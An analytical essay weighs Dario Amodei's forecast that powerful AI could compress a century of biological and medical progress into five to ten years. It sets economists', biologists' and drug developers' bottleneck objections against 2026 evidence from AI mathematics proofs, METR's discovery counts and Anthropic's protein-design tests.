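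Cowen argued to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that more intelligence makes every other constraint more binding, so the marginal value of still more intelligence falls. He pointed out that most of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to provide it is not scarce. Patel objected that AI could also supply other scarce qualities, such as diligence, and could write the FDA the best report it had ever seen. He added that China's economy grew by about 10% a year for decades once its policies changed. Cowen replied that China had started from an income of around $200 a head. A poor country can copy existing technology, so China is a weak precedent for growth at the frontier, but it does show that institutional limits can loosen quickly.

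Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Cowen's main forecast is that AI will add about half a percentage point to annual economic growth, and New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) shows that he still held roughly this view in June 2026. Growth of 2.5% instead of 2% makes an economy about a fifth larger after 40 years. This forecast is compatible with much faster progress in a few sciences, because Cowen estimates that government, health care, education and nonprofits make up about half of the US economy and expects them to adopt AI slowly.

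The gap is narrower on research itself. Cowen told Patel that a drug that would have taken 20 years might now take ten. That would double the speed of a single project, close to the 2.5-fold gain in the worked example. Amodei's tenfold gain is for biology as a whole, including many projects in parallel, so both estimates could be right.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls the inputs that hold everything else back "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, published in the summer of 2026, he accepts that AI may speed up economic growth but expects weak links to slow the acceleration. He observes that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models this with an elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1. *Why Economists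 and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites forecasts from the same work that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100.

The transistor example is weaker evidence about powerful AI than it looks, because computers made a small share of tasks vastly faster and left the rest to people. In Amdahl's law, *s* became enormous while *p* stayed small. Powerful AI would by definition be able to do nearly all work that people can do through a computer, so it would raise *p* as well. If *p* rises from 0.6 to 0.95, the ceiling rises from 2.5 to 20. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, describes a recent model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), one of Bayesian Investor's main disagreements with Jones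 is about timing. Jones's fastest scenario has growth reaching 13% a year by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, because automation would come earlier than Jones allows.

People can also move to whatever work remains. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) models an economy in which AI cheaply does all but a fraction *f* of tasks. If *f* is 10% and everyone moves to the remaining tasks, each of those gets ten times as much labour. Output then rises tenfold even if no task can substitute for another, and a hundredfold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. This could be a one-time gain, after which growth returns to its old rate. The model also assumes that extra workers increase output in whatever tasks remain. They would ease a shortage of nurses, but they wouldn't speed up a cell culture that takes two weeks to grow.

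Bottlenecks also become more valuable as other things become plentiful. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) defines a task as a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless either the amount of that task or the value of a little more of it also grows without limit. If drug approval holds up many cures, companies and patients will press hard for faster approval. Cowen's water example is a reason not to rely on this, since clean water is already extremely valuable to the people who still lack it.

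Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities may advance rapidly, but they expect most of the delay to come after invention. Developers have to turn a capability into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. They point to air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century despite the obvious drawbacks. They think AI cannot remove these limits by improving its own design, because the limits lie outside it. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan illustrates the delay with figures from an early stage of adoption, when about 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

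This is a strong argument about how soon most people will feel the benefits of AI, but a weaker one against a claim about discovery, because a laboratory can find a cure years before hospitals adopt it. Cowen also passes on a concern missing from Amodei's list. Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) quotes a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who warned that AI might help the fishermen but "wouldn't change what is in the pond". If the most useful discoveries in a field have already been made, even perfect researchers would find little.

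### Whether greater intelligence needs fewer experiments

Other critics think Amodei overstates the limits. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that AI would put many times more intellectual work into his bottlenecks than civilisation has ever put into any topic, and doubts that anyone can be confident there is no way to speed up or avoid most of them. Another asks why AI should find tools that cut through complexity only in biology, where Amodei says a few such tools have driven much of the progress.

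Yudkowsky gave the boldest version of this view in 2008, in the short story *That Alien Message*. Humanity, with an average IQ of 140, receives a message from another universe through flickering stars, at one bit a second. Each image takes about a month and a half to arrive, and the next begins ten years later. By thinking hard about a few images, people work out much of the physics of the senders' world. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently, and that a superintelligence watching a falling apple by webcam would be seriously considering general relativity by the third frame.

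In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal replied that the frames do not contain the necessary information. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each with billions of times that force. The video would show them falling side by side with no visible pull between them, which taken alone counts against Newton's theory. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory using a heavy ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out air currents. Evidence for general relativity came from centuries of precise observations of Mercury. titotal accepts that an AI with the same information could work out the laws of physics much faster than people did, but argues that it would still need the experiments.

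Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis. Inventing a hypothesis takes less evidence than confirming it, but in science the confirmation is usually the slow part.

Information theory gives a rough estimate of how many experiments better design could save. An experiment with a yes-or-no result provides at most one bit of information, so distinguishing between 1,024 equally likely hypotheses takes at least ten such experiments on average. If experiments are chosen so badly that the researcher could predict each result with 90% confidence, each provides only 0.47 bits, and the search takes at least 21. Perfect planning would roughly halve the number of experiments. Instruments that record thousands of useful facts at once could save many more, which fits Amodei's emphasis on new measurement tools.

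Suppose the ten-year project's four years of waiting consist of four one-year experiments, each building on the last. With thinking 100 times faster, the project takes 4.06 years. If better design reduces the four experiments to two, it takes 2.06 years, a gain of 4.9 times. If one experiment is enough, it takes 1.06 years, a gain of 9.4 times. A gain of tenfold or more would require a faster experiment or a way to do without it. Amodei thinks AI may provide some of both in biology, by developing cell and animal models or simulations that predict more accurately what will happen in people.

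## The argument for a century of biology in five to ten years

Amodei calls his central prediction the "compressed 21st century". He expects that once powerful AI exists, biology and medicine will make as much progress in 5 to 10 years as human scientists would otherwise have made in 50 to 100. He reasons that AI could do a biologist's whole job, that a few discoveries drive most progress in the field, and that a shortage of talent holds those discoveries back. He thinks many of them could be made at the same time, and that new treatments would follow after a fairly short delay. Most of the objections come from people who run laboratories or develop drugs.

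### AI as a virtual biologist

Biologists often say that AI can analyse data better but cannot produce more data or improve its quality. Amodei replies that powerful AI would be a "virtual biologist". It would choose experiments, invent new measurement methods, and carry out the work by operating laboratory robots or instructing people, as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. He says the most common misunderstanding of his view is that he means a tool for analysing data.

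Powerful AI has these skills by definition, so the dispute is over how much an AI without a body can speed up laboratory work. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a November 2024 reply to the essay, McCarty shared Amodei's hopes but argued that many bottlenecks in biology are biophysical rather than computational. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, a step in nearly every molecular biology experiment, takes up to a week, and human cells divide only about once a day.

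McCarty also quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse. Rodriques's London laboratory took six months to discover that one of its projects was failing because a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was disrupting an enzyme reaction. A robot would have to notice an unexpected oily film in a dish to catch such a fault, and Rodriques expects people to stay closely involved until robots can do that. Jacob Kimmel, head of the longevity company NewLimit, similarly said in Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* (August 2026) that engineers still cannot reproduce anything like the human hand.

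Amodei acknowledges that people can do the work that robots cannot, but their working hours then become a limiting factor. A tenfold increase in experimental results would require more technicians, better robots or experiments that each reveal more.

Some experiments could become faster or cheaper. McCarty mentions a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for *E. coli*, the usual laboratory species. The Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping every connection in a mouse's brain would take 17 years and cost $10 billion. The nonprofit E11 Bio hopes to develop technology that would do it for under $100 million. McCarty thinks people could remove such bottlenecks without AI, though probably more slowly.

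Anthropic's work in biology has begun by giving AI a more modest role. Its head of life sciences partnerships, Jonah Cool, said Amodei's essay had inspired him, but the projects he described in Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) use AI agents for analysis, annotation and coordination. The company is also setting up laboratories for physical experiments, according to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026).

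### Whether talent is the limit

Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing, better microscopes, the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He believes such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented, creative researchers, and he gives three signs that talent is the limiting factor.

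- A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck.
- Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier.
- The successful projects often had little money or began as afterthoughts, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than resources.

CRISPR is his main example of a late discovery. He says scientists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. In fact, scientists in the 1980s had found only a strange pattern of repeated DNA, and nobody knew what it did. The Broad Institute's *CRISPR Timeline* credits the Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica with first describing a CRISPR region in 1993. In 2005 he reported that it contained fragments matching viruses that attack bacteria, and so proposed that it was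 an immune system. Another group found Cas9, the enzyme that cuts the DNA, in the same year. By 2012 researchers had shown that they could direct Cas9 to cut a sequence of their choice, so it took about seven years to turn a known immune system into an editing tool.

The earlier delay had several causes. Mojica said in Technology Networks' *Francis Mojica* that grant reviewers had pressed him to study the repeats in *E. coli*, where the system turned out to be inactive, and he spent many years without getting results. A cleverer researcher might have switched species sooner, but finding out where the system worked still required experiments.

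Other parts of the story fit Amodei's claim that a lack of support often delays promising work. Mojica's laboratory went years without funding, according to Scientific American's *5 Big Mysteries about CRISPR's Origins*, and senior scientists advised him not to care so much about repeats. He had his insight about the immune system in 2003, but journal rejections delayed its publication by two years, according to Mètode's *The Nobel Prize that went by*. In both cases, institutions held back a talented researcher who was already at work. AI could help by testing neglected ideas cheaply, but brilliant new scientists who faced the same committees and journals might wait just as long.

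In hindsight, it is also easy to underestimate how much searching a discovery takes. The scientists who discouraged Mojica pointed out that many organisms have repeats, and histories of science seldom include the oddities that led nowhere. If one oddity in 1,000 leads to a major tool and nobody can tell which, finding it may take hundreds of investigations.

The success of small projects also doesn't show that money matters little. If 95% of projects were small and produced 90% of breakthroughs, a large project would still be about twice as likely as a small one to produce a breakthrough. Similarly, the same people may keep making discoveries partly because their first success brought them money, staff and equipment.

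Amodei's signs are therefore weaker than they look, although they do not have to hold for every discovery. His argument depends on there being many overlooked connections in existing knowledge, and he believes hundreds of discoveries remain to be made. He cites AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a proof of principle, but acknowledges that it is a narrow tool.

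Transformer argues that AlphaFold had unusual advantages. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, a huge, orderly collection of measured structures, and scientists already knew how to check its answers. No such collection exists for cancer, which is more than 200 diseases. Researchers also usually kill a cell when they measure its contents, so they cannot watch that cell change. McCarty writes that even in a simple organism like *E. coli*, nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein without trying it.

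These are good reasons to doubt that AI could work out biology from existing data. They are weaker objections to Amodei's claim about discoveries, because the tools he has in mind are valuable for producing new and better data.

### What a tenfold rate would deliver

Amodei thinks many of these discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so scientists could pursue them in parallel. He concludes that powerful AI could make them at ten times today's rate or more. His phrase "50 to 100 years in 5 to 10" is looser, since it covers speedups from fivefold (50 years in ten) to twentyfold (100 years in five).

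Ten times as many major discoveries would not automatically mean ten times as much progress. If these discoveries account for a share *f* of progress and everything else continues at its old pace, the overall speedup is

10*f* + (1 − *f*)

If *f* is one half, progress is 5.5 times as fast, so a decade brings 55 years' worth, which just reaches the low end of the forecast. Amodei expects more because he thinks everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from these discoveries.

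The first results would also take time. Suppose that progress continues at the old rate for *L* years, until the first AI-led projects bear fruit, and then runs *r* times as fast. After *T* years, the total in years of ordinary progress is

*L* + *r*(*T* − *L*)

If progress sped up tenfold after a three-year delay, ten years would deliver 73 years of progress, but five years would deliver only 23. Getting 50 years of progress in five would take a 23.5-fold speedup after the same delay, so the five-year forecast is much harder to meet than the ten-year one.

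With the same delay, achieving the 1,000 years of progress in a decade that Amodei considers possible would require a rate of about 142. No rate could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because the year would end before the first results arrived. Amodei notes that to avoid the delay, researchers would have to get a great deal right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of microscopes and laboratories.

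### Whether better tools produce better medicines

The history of the drug industry is a reason not to assume that medicine will advance as fast as its tools. In 2012 the investment analyst Jack Scannell and his colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, which is roughly a hundredfold fall over 60 years. They called this Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's law describes the steady improvement of computer chips.

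Many research tools improved greatly while drug research became less productive. According to McCarty, sequencing a human genome cost $100 million in 2001 and $700 in 2021. Yet the number of new drugs approved each year has stayed at around 50, according to Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, which also describes productivity as still falling. Scannell is slightly more hopeful. He told Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* (2026) that the number of drugs per billion dollars has been roughly flat since 2010.

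Scannell gives four causes for the long decline. Every new drug has to improve on a growing stock of cheap old ones, regulators have become more cautious, companies have got used to solving problems by spending more, and researchers have overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would help. Powerful AI could lower research costs and help researchers choose which drugs to develop. But new drugs would still have to improve on older ones, and each success would make that harder.

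Eroom's law shows that scientists can get vastly better tools without getting more drugs for their money. This does not refute Amodei's forecast, because the law measures approvals per dollar and the forecast is about progress per year. The law also counts a cure the same as a marginal improvement.

One explanation is that the cells and animals used to test drugs are poor predictors of what will happen in people. Scannell points out that about 90% of drug projects fail in people, although presumably nearly all of them had worked in mice or cells. His research found that increasing the correlation between laboratory and patient results by about 0.1 can be worth as much as testing 100 times as many compounds.

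A simple calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose that laboratory scores and results in patients both follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ. On average, the top scorer among *n* compounds will then beat the average compound in patients by

ρ × *m*(*n*)

standard deviations, where *m*(*n*) is the expected highest of *n* scores. This is 3.85 for 10,000 compounds and 4.86 for a million. Testing 100 times as many compounds therefore improves the winner by 26%, about as much as raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5.

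Millions of AI scientists relying on the same misleading mouse experiments would therefore gain surprisingly little. Scannell says feeding AI data from poor biological models just produces more wrong answers per second. The same calculation supports Amodei's hope that AI will develop better cell and animal models, because even a small improvement would be very valuable.

Scannell adds that incentives have held this work back. A company that pays for a better model may lose its advantage as soon as competitors learn which target its drug acts on, and academics earn little prestige by checking whether a mouse disease resembles the human one. AI could make better models much cheaper to develop, but companies would still find it hard to profit from them.

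Scannell, who now runs a biotechnology company, thinks AI is very useful in drug research but calls the wilder forecasts "just preposterous". He compares the present to the early electrification of factories. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts, so productivity hardly changed. The big gains came over the next 20 or 30 years, as they rebuilt their factories around electricity. If drug research needs a similar reorganisation, the science could move quickly while patients waited much longer for new drugs.

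### How fast clinical trials could go

Amodei blames slow trials largely on weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends survival by only a few months, and researchers have to weigh that benefit against serious side effects. He thinks regulators could arguably have approved the Covid vaccines in about two months instead of nine. He allows about a year for a very effective drug to get through the whole process, which would leave time for "a few tries" within 5 to 10 years.

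Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, says in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that a later version of this argument confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. She mistakenly attributes a remark about one-year trials to Amodei instead of the interviewer, Patel, but the figure is close to the one in Amodei's essay.

Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, is her main example. Scientists have an unusually good rat model for it, and 83.7% of its Phase III trials (the large studies that usually come before approval) succeed, compared with an average of 57.8% for all diseases. Yet these trials enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion, because researchers have to wait for enough participants to break bones. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

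This shows that a high chance of success does not make a trial short, but Amodei's essay relies on drugs having larger effects, not on their being more likely to succeed. Under common standards of statistical reliability, a trial that compares two equal groups by counting events such as fractures needs about 42/(ln *h*)² events in total, where *h* is the event rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. A trial of a drug that prevents 30% of fractures needs about 330 fractures, while a trial of one that prevents 70% needs only 29. With 10,000 people and a 1% yearly fracture rate without treatment, the trial would take nearly four years for the weaker drug and less than six months for the stronger one.

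The Covid vaccines could also be tested quickly because the disease was spreading fast. The Pfizer-BioNTech trial enrolled about 43,000 people and collected 170 cases in under four months. Vaccine developers could not have worked that quickly on a rare disease, or on one that takes decades to appear. A six-month trial would also miss side effects that take years to develop.

To save time, researchers can measure a surrogate endpoint, an early sign such as bone density that predicts the outcome patients care about. Teslo thinks AI can help find such signs, but the effort to get regulators to accept bone density took 12 years. She blames scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process. She also argues that AI will need much more data from people to design better drugs, and that this data must come from trials running at today's speed. Among other remedies, she proposes Australia's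 system, in which an ethics committee can approve most early trials without prior permission from the regulator. Industry leaders told her that trials start about twice as fast there as in the United States.

Trial capacity could also run short. About 10% of drugs that enter human trials succeed, so 50 approvals a year imply about 500 new candidates. If nearly all of them worked, approvals would rise about tenfold, but more drugs would reach Phase III because fewer would drop out early. Assuming one Phase III trial per drug, 50 approvals take about 87 of these trials at today's Phase III success rate. With nearly every drug working, 500 approvals would take about 500 trials, nearly six times as many, and each would need patients and clinics.

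Amodei shares some of this concern. In February 2026 he told Patel that AI would speed up drug discovery so much that the approval pipeline would "get jammed up". In June he called for rules that would move very effective treatments through the system faster, as Transformer reports. His forecast therefore depends partly on governments making such changes.

### The predictions for health

Amodei uses a century of ordinary progress as a guide to list what medicine might achieve in those 5 to 10 years. He says he did not use a rigorous method to make the list.

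- **Infectious disease:** reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections, though fast-evolving hospital bacteria could be stubborn.
- **Cancer:** the elimination of most cancer, with possible reductions of 95% or more in both cases and deaths.
- **Genetic disease:** prevention of most cases by screening embryos, and cures for most living patients through a safer successor to CRISPR.
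- **Alzheimer's disease:** prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means, but damage that has already occurred may be very hard to reverse.
- **Mental illness:** cures or very effective treatments for most conditions, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction. Amodei notes that he is not an expert in psychiatry.
- **Lifespan:** a doubling, to about 150 years.

He supports the cancer prediction by noting that death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that pace, they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. A 95% reduction, his most hopeful figure, would take 148 years.

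The trend behind the lifespan prediction is weaker. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century, and Amodei suggests that another century of progress could double it again. As he recognises, much of the earlier rise came from preventing deaths in childhood. In 1900, a ten-year-old in the United States could expect to live to about 61. Today the figure is about 79, only 30% higher. Medicine would have to slow ageing itself to double life expectancy again. Amodei points to drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and to turtles that live for 200 years.

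He adds in a footnote that scientists might double the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years without yet knowing they had done so. Nobody on record has lived beyond 122, so nobody could reach 150 within a decade. A trial might show that a drug sharply lowers the death rate among old people, but not that the benefit would last for another 70 years. Amodei thinks reliable biological measures of ageing might be the most important missing tool, but researchers would need long studies to confirm that those measures predict survival.

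In November 2026 he gave investors a simpler version of the forecast in a video for Anthropic's share sale, described in TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness could cease to be major unsolved problems in less than ten years. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that the 2024 timeline depended on powerful AI arriving first, and that the goals had differed by disease. For heart disease, the essay's goal was only better treatment. Counting from the video also shortens the time available, since powerful AI that arrived at the end of 2027 would have less than nine years left.

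*Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, and other doctors called the timeline impossible. In *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) wrote that cancer is more than one disease and would take longer than a decade to eradicate, and he dismissed curing mental illness that quickly as fantasy. Three months earlier, Amodei himself had posted that most people find talk of AI curing cancer deceptive, and that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises.

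### Poor countries, government and work

Amodei is less confident that everyone would benefit. He notes that output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and that corruption and weak institutions make it hard for poor countries to catch up. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. Some advances, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine, would be easier to distribute than today's treatments. But as he told Patel, the world has had a polio vaccine for decades and is still trying to reach the last cases.

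For economic growth in poor countries, he offers only a "dream scenario" of 20% a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa up to China's current output per person, about $13,000, in 5 to 10 years. Starting from $2,000, output per person would be about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so reaching $13,000 would take slightly more than ten years even in the dream scenario. If the population also grew by 2.5% a year, output per person would reach only about $9,700 after a decade.

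He is even more doubtful about politics. He sees "no strong reason" to think that AI will favour democracy or peace, because it could improve propaganda and surveillance as easily as medicine. He wants a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in powerful AI and share the benefits with countries that support it. He suggests that AI could also make courts in democracies fairer and help people get the public services they are entitled to, but he calls these ideas somewhat vague and possibly "unrealistically utopian".

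He makes almost no firm predictions about work. He expects that as long as AI is better at only 90% of a job, people will concentrate on the remaining 10% and become more productive. In the long run, he thinks AI will be so capable and cheap that this will stop working, and society will need a new way to organise the economy. He suspects that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be only a small part of the solution.

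## Whether science had sped up by the end of 2026

Amodei's forecast for biology cannot have failed yet, because its 5 to 10 years start when powerful AI arrives. But his account of limiting factors implies an order that people can already check. Even today's weaker AI should first speed up fields that need only thought and computers, then laboratory biology, and finally medicine.

### Results in mathematics and cryptography

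Mathematicians don't need a laboratory, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. In 2026, AI solved several math problems that people had failed to solve for decades, with widely varying amounts of human help.

The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. In the summer, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude improved a lower bound in a closely related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, but did not prove the hypothesis. Anthropic describes the result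 as an unintended by-product of Sumner's request. Two of its mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then worked out what Claude had found and how it related to earlier research.

At the time, Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. This time an expert had steered the work. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

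Alpöge and Claude Fable had already found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about polynomial formulas that move every point in space to another point. It says that other polynomial formulas can always undo the move if a measure of how the original formulas stretch space near each point has the same nonzero value everywhere. The counterexample shows this is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

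OpenAI had two results of similar importance. In May, one of its internal models disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Scientific American reports that in September another internal model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes predict infinite speeds. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denies this, but if Buckmaster is right, people supplied part of the approach.

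Google DeepMind's work in cryptography had more human direction. Digg reported in November 2026 that DeepMind's AI agents, guided by human experts, had within weeks found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an outdated encryption standard that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. One is a way around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring keys in bulk.

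METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) points out that even when a prompt is simple, experts may have helped to choose the problem, train the model or verify the answer. Companies also choose which results to announce and seldom publish their failed attempts, so famous successes are poor evidence of the pace of a whole field.

### METR's counts of discoveries

METR's August study avoids some of this problem by counting discoveries whether or not AI played a part. METR used AI agents to collect public records in computer security, mathematics and algorithms, then looked for a change in slope around January 2026. It checked the agents' work but warns that some mistakes probably remain.

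The clearest change was in security flaws. The last column below shows METR's part-year counts for 2026, converted to a yearly rate and divided by the 2025 total.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026, up to the date shown | 2026 rate relative to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times |
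| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times |

According to the records, AI found 15 of the 36 cURL flaws and at least 18 of the 39 in OpenSSL, but only 1.3% of Microsoft's. Some finders may not have mentioned AI, and others may just have looked harder. The companies have put money into the search. In April, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using its Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws.

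Danger and safety do not necessarily rise in proportion to the number of known flaws. METR quotes the security company VulnCheck, which found that the number of known flaws grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have used grew by only 10%, though more attacks may follow. Some of the extra flaws in cURL were more than trivial. The share rated low in severity fell from 7 of 9 to 22 of 36, even though 12 of the 15 credited to AI had that rating.

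METR found that progress in mathematics had probably sped up, but the change was hard to measure. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers to the field's main preprint server in July 2026, about twice the 2025 monthly average of 368, but some papers contribute very little. Lists of open problems are a better guide to quality. Ben Green, a mathematician at Oxford, keeps a list of about 100, of which mathematicians solved just under two a year from 2019 to 2025. Between his December 2025 revision and METR's August study, people and AI resolved two more problems and half of another. AI contributed to two of these three results.

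Since then the evidence has become stronger. In August METR considered the seven Millennium Prize Problems, chosen in 2000, too few to reveal a trend, because mathematicians had solved only one. Two more, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, were solved within three months. At the old rate of one solution in 26 years, the chance of two or more in a three-month period would be about 1 in 20,000. This is strong evidence that something has changed, but not that all of mathematics has sped up nearly as much, since AI companies aim their best models at the most famous problems.

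Surprisingly, METR's study found no clear acceleration in any of the seven measures of algorithmic progress it tracked. These included the strength of the chess program Stockfish, the speed of commercial software for planning and scheduling, and the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and its developers credit a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. In a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible, an AI system set the latest accepted record, cutting the previous time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but human entrants had made gains of that size before.

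Amodei's framework would put work on algorithms among the first fields to speed up, because it needs no cells or patients and a computer can check the results in minutes or hours. METR calls the lack of acceleration "somewhat of a puzzle" and suggests several possible reasons, including lower spending, tasks that suit AI less well, and secrecy at AI companies, which have good reason to keep faster training methods to themselves. Some of the seven measures may also have little room left to improve.

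A large speedup in one part of a process can have little effect on the whole. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up one part of the software used to train its Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, that part must have taken up only about 5% of training time.

As AI makes proofs easier to produce, the limiting factor in mathematics becomes people's ability to choose good questions and understand the answers. Lean can check 17 million lines in a day, but nobody can read that many in a day. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki expected AI to settle almost all of today's open questions by the end of 2026, with people understanding few of the solutions. METR calls this forecast extreme.

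### Faster steps in the laboratory

In biology, the best evidence that a step of research has become faster comes from an Anthropic experiment with outside testing. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body, so an early step in drug research is often to design a molecule that binds to a chosen target protein. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes how Claude designed small binding proteins for 15 targets. Claude chose where on each target the new protein should attach, ran existing specialist design programs and selected its best candidates, in sessions of 24 or 48 hours. Staff gave it a long initial prompt but no scientific guidance after that.

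Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience then made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 bound to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that bound. Success rates ranged from 23% to 35% depending on the model and set-up, compared with 10% to 15% in typical projects. None of 90 designs worked against the remaining target, a smooth bacterial protein with little for a binder to attach to.

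This is stronger evidence than most company announcements because it includes the failures and other people did the testing. But Anthropic chose the targets, mostly well-studied ones that researchers use as benchmarks, and left out a sixteenth because the laboratory data were inconclusive. The typical success rate comes from a public database of other people's projects, which may have had harder targets or less computing power.

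Testing the proteins still took weeks. If design and testing once took four weeks each, cutting design to two days would shorten the cycle from 56 days to 30, less than a twofold gain. A higher success rate also helps, because a laboratory can get the same number of working binders from about half as many designs. Anthropic describes a binder as only the first step towards a drug and says that many delays in drug development have more to do with policy and operations than with science.

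Its second test was in chemistry. Claude used raw data from a contract laboratory to identify the hydrogen atoms in a compound in 23 minutes and measure its purity in 19. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement. But the laboratory's records show only about two minutes of hands-on work for the hydrogen analysis, so most of the four days was waiting. The test also covered only one routine sample.

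Scientists who use Claude report even larger gains in analysis. Anthropic's *How scientists are using Claude to accelerate research and discovery* (2026) describes Biomni, a Stanford system that took 20 minutes to search for genes linked to a trait, a task that can take months. In Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), the epidemiologist Stephen Francis says his group now analyses inherited risks of brain tumours in about a tenth of the time and checked the results independently. Buntz's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (2025) reports that the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk cut the preparation of clinical study documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes.

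All these examples reached the public through Anthropic, which sells the software and has no reason to publicise customers who gained little. They also involve data and documents, the easiest parts of biology for AI to speed up. A laboratory that analyses its data faster may only reach its next shortage sooner. Jonah Cool of Anthropic gave Fortune the example of a scientist who wants to run 100 experiments but has money for ten.

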